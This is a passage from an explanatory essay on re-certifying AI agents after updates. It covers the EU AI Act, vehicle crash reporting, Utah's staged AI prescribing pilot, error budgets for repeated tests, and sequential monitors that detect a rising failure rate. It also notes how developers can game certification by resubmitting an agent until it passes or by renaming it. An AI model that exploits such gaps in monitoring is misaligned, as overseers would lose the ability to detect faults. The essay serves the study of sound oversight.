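A plan like this could suit routine changes to the dock agent, such as new opening hours. It is less suited to a new language model. The retailer could specify the tests in advance, but it couldn't describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will differ from the current one. Tests written for the old model's weaknesses may miss the new model's.

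The EU AI Act (2024) applies a similar principle to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

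Planned retraining of a hiring agent could therefore go ahead without a new assessment, but using the agent to decide promotions would require one. An unplanned, silent update to the underlying model that made the agent discriminate would probably count as a substantial modification, but the agent's provider might not know it had happened.

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside laboratory. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The dock agent would probably not count as high-risk.

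### Monitoring and staged release

Regulators of automated vehicles put more weight on what happens after release. Since 2021 the US road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its June 2025 rules require reports of the most serious crashes within five days. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a self-driving vehicle, monitor it in use, and restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

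California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits shows that this kind of monitoring can let a regulator act quickly once it has the facts, but can fail when the regulator depends on the company for them. On October 2, 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state suspended the permits 22 days later and said Cruise had at first not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

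An academic proposal called dynamic certification would build monitoring into the certificate from the start. The certifier keeps a list of permitted combinations of use and context and revises it as evidence arrives, instead of issuing a single pass or fail. Testing moves from the laboratory to closely supervised trials and then to monitored use, and it can return to an earlier stage. The approach resembles drug approval, where regulators first allow a drug for limited uses and later allow more.

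The proposal's main example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if it lands on a delivery robot. The engineers model the streets as a grid, use variables for uncertain quantities such as the chance of losing the signal, and calculate which routes keep the risk acceptable. If trials show more lost signals than expected, they recalculate and remove some routes.

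The dock agent's list might at first allow only bookings from known suppliers with an empty note field, and later allow free-text notes too. After an update, the certifier could shorten the list and leave the rest of the certificate in force. But nobody has a grid for a negotiation, so the certifier would have to use sampled results to decide which contexts to allow, and would need enough samples for each one.

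Utah has begun a staged release of this kind. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

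In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. If the first 100 prescriptions were all sound, they would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician notices every error, that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. If the model were replaced at patient 300, the count would have to start again for the calculation to hold.

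The weekly sample gives much weaker protection. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, the physician checks 20, and a change raises the error rate to 1%. Each week's sample has only an 18% chance of including an error. The physician would take five or six weeks on average to find one, and by then about 11 patients would have received a faulty prescription. Utah also limits the harm by restricting the AI to creams and similar treatments.

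### The errors of repeated testing

Repeating a test also repeats its chance of being wrong. If a sound agent has a 5% chance of failing each of twelve independent monthly tests, the chance that it fails at least once in the year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The same calculation applies to a developer who keeps submitting an unsound agent until it passes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, twelve attempts give a 46% chance of a certificate. Certifying an agent after a single pass therefore puts its customers at risk, although requiring it to pass every test risks false rejection.

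The problem grows quickly when a scheme has several tests. AIUC-1's six kinds of outside testing, repeated quarterly, would give at least 24 verdicts a year. If these were independent and a sound agent had a 5% chance of failing each test, 71% of sound agents would fail at least one of 24 tests in a year.

A laboratory can limit the number of attempts and use fresh cases each time, as in the dock agent's update. A per-agent limit is easy to evade if a developer can rename the product and apply again, so the limit has to count attempts with any version of substantially the same agent, at any laboratory.

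A shared error budget fixes the total risk and divides it among the tests. With a 5% budget and twelve attempts, each may have a false-acceptance rate of $5\%/12$, or about 0.42%. The total then stays within 5% even if the tests are not independent. The price is more trials. These are the figures for a requirement that the agent fail less than 1% of the time, when the laboratory allows no failures:

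| Attempts sharing the budget | Chance of a wrong pass at 5% each | Error rate allowed per attempt | Failure-free trials per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 299 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 368 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 437 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.42% | 546 |

Longer failure-free tests also reject more good agents, so a laboratory must allow some failures to control both errors. The earlier plan for separating 95% success from 90% needed 300 trials with both error rates at 5%, but needs about 770 with both at 0.42%.

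A certifier could divide the budget unevenly between tests, using more of it on major updates, where a fault is more likely, and less on routine monthly checks. But it has to decide on the split before seeing the results. It also has to know roughly how many tests to expect, because a developer that updates twice as often as planned will use up the budget halfway through the year.

Monitoring raises the same problem in a more severe form, because a monitor may check the results after every booking. The betting method behind Wald's sequential test can handle this. Here the tester bets $1 that the agent's failure rate has risen from the certified 5% to 10%. After $f$ failures and $s$ successes, the tester has

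$$M = \left(\frac{0.10}{0.05}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{s}$$

As before, the tester can raise the alarm as soon as the bet reaches $20, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% no matter how often they check.

However, a long period of good behaviour leaves the tester with almost no money to bet. After 1,000 bookings at a 5% failure rate, the dollar will typically have shrunk to less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent. If the agent then gets worse, the bet needs about 950 more bookings to reach $20, compared with 145 for a new bet.

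A monitor can deal with this by starting a new $1 bet each month and raising the alarm threshold to $240. Each bet then has at most a 1 in 240 chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance over twelve months to at most 5%. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, a bet that starts after the change takes about 265 bookings on average to reach $240. The false-alarm guarantee still depends on the bookings being independent, so failures among twenty similar requests from one supplier on the same morning could set off a false alarm.

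### Cost, delay and disclosure

Some harm still occurs with this monitor. At ten bookings a day, 265 bookings take nearly four weeks, and about 26 of them fail, roughly twice as many as at the certified rate. That may be tolerable for delivery slots, which staff can usually rearrange, but not for payments or medical treatment. There the certifier needs limits that work before the first failure, such as the payment gateway or Utah's list of permitted treatments.

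Repeated testing also favours large developers. The laboratory needs the same number of trials whether an agent has 10 customers or 10,000. If each update costs $20,000 to test, the small developer spends $2,000 per customer and the large one spends $2. The small developer may therefore update less often, which could delay security fixes. AIUC suggests that firms pool some of the work on shared providers. This could spread the cost of testing a common model, but each developer would still have to test its own instructions and tools.

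Another objection is that re-certification is too slow. CompliancePoint estimates that an organisation with AI governance already in place can obtain an AIUC-1 certificate in five to ten weeks. A targeted re-test should be quicker, but Anthropic introduced and withdrew its limit on answer length within four days. A certifier cannot repeat a full audit at that pace. It could instead run automatic tests before each release and save the slower human review for larger changes. For urgent security fixes, it might let the developer release first and test within a few days, with the agent's permissions reduced until then.

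Re-certification works better if the certifier knows when something has changed, but providers often don't disclose changes. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a technical remedy called TRACE, an open format for recording the software an agent ran, the policies in force and the tools it used. Secure hardware signs each record so that any later alteration can be detected. A certifier could compare these records with the certified configuration and automatically suspend the certificate if they differed.

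For the dock agent, the model's provider would also have to produce such records, since a record of the retailer's own software wouldn't reveal a change on the provider's servers. Even a genuine record doesn't show that the agent behaved well, because it could prove that the certified version double-booked the dock.

### Certifying the developer

A certifier could avoid reassessing an agent after every update by assessing how its developer manages AI instead. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, takes this approach, and ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. Certificates last three years, with surveillance audits in between, according to startiso's *Maintaining Compliance*.

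An auditor of the dock agent's developer might check that someone is responsible for each change, that tests come before releases, and that staff record and investigate failures. The certificate can remain valid through any number of model updates because it isn't tied to a particular version. For the same reason, a buyer can't learn the agent's failure rate from it. A developer could follow its procedures perfectly and still release an agent that double-books one delivery in ten, if its own policy allowed that error rate.

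In 2017 the FDA began a pilot of a similar idea with nine companies, including Apple and Roche. The agency explored whether a developer with a proven record of quality could bring software to market with less review of each product. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such an approach would need a change in the law.

Good management can still reduce the testing that each update needs. In the Bayesian calculation by Zhao and colleagues, the dock agent's update needed 192 failure-free trials if the assessor was 80% confident that it was no worse than the old version, but only 20 if the assessor was 99% confident. A developer's record could help justify such confidence, but it would take a long time to build. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the developer's updates do harm would take 59 harmless updates in a row, and showing that fewer than 1% do would take 299. At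 one update a week, 299 updates take almost six years, and the record would still be weak evidence about the first update to a new kind of model.
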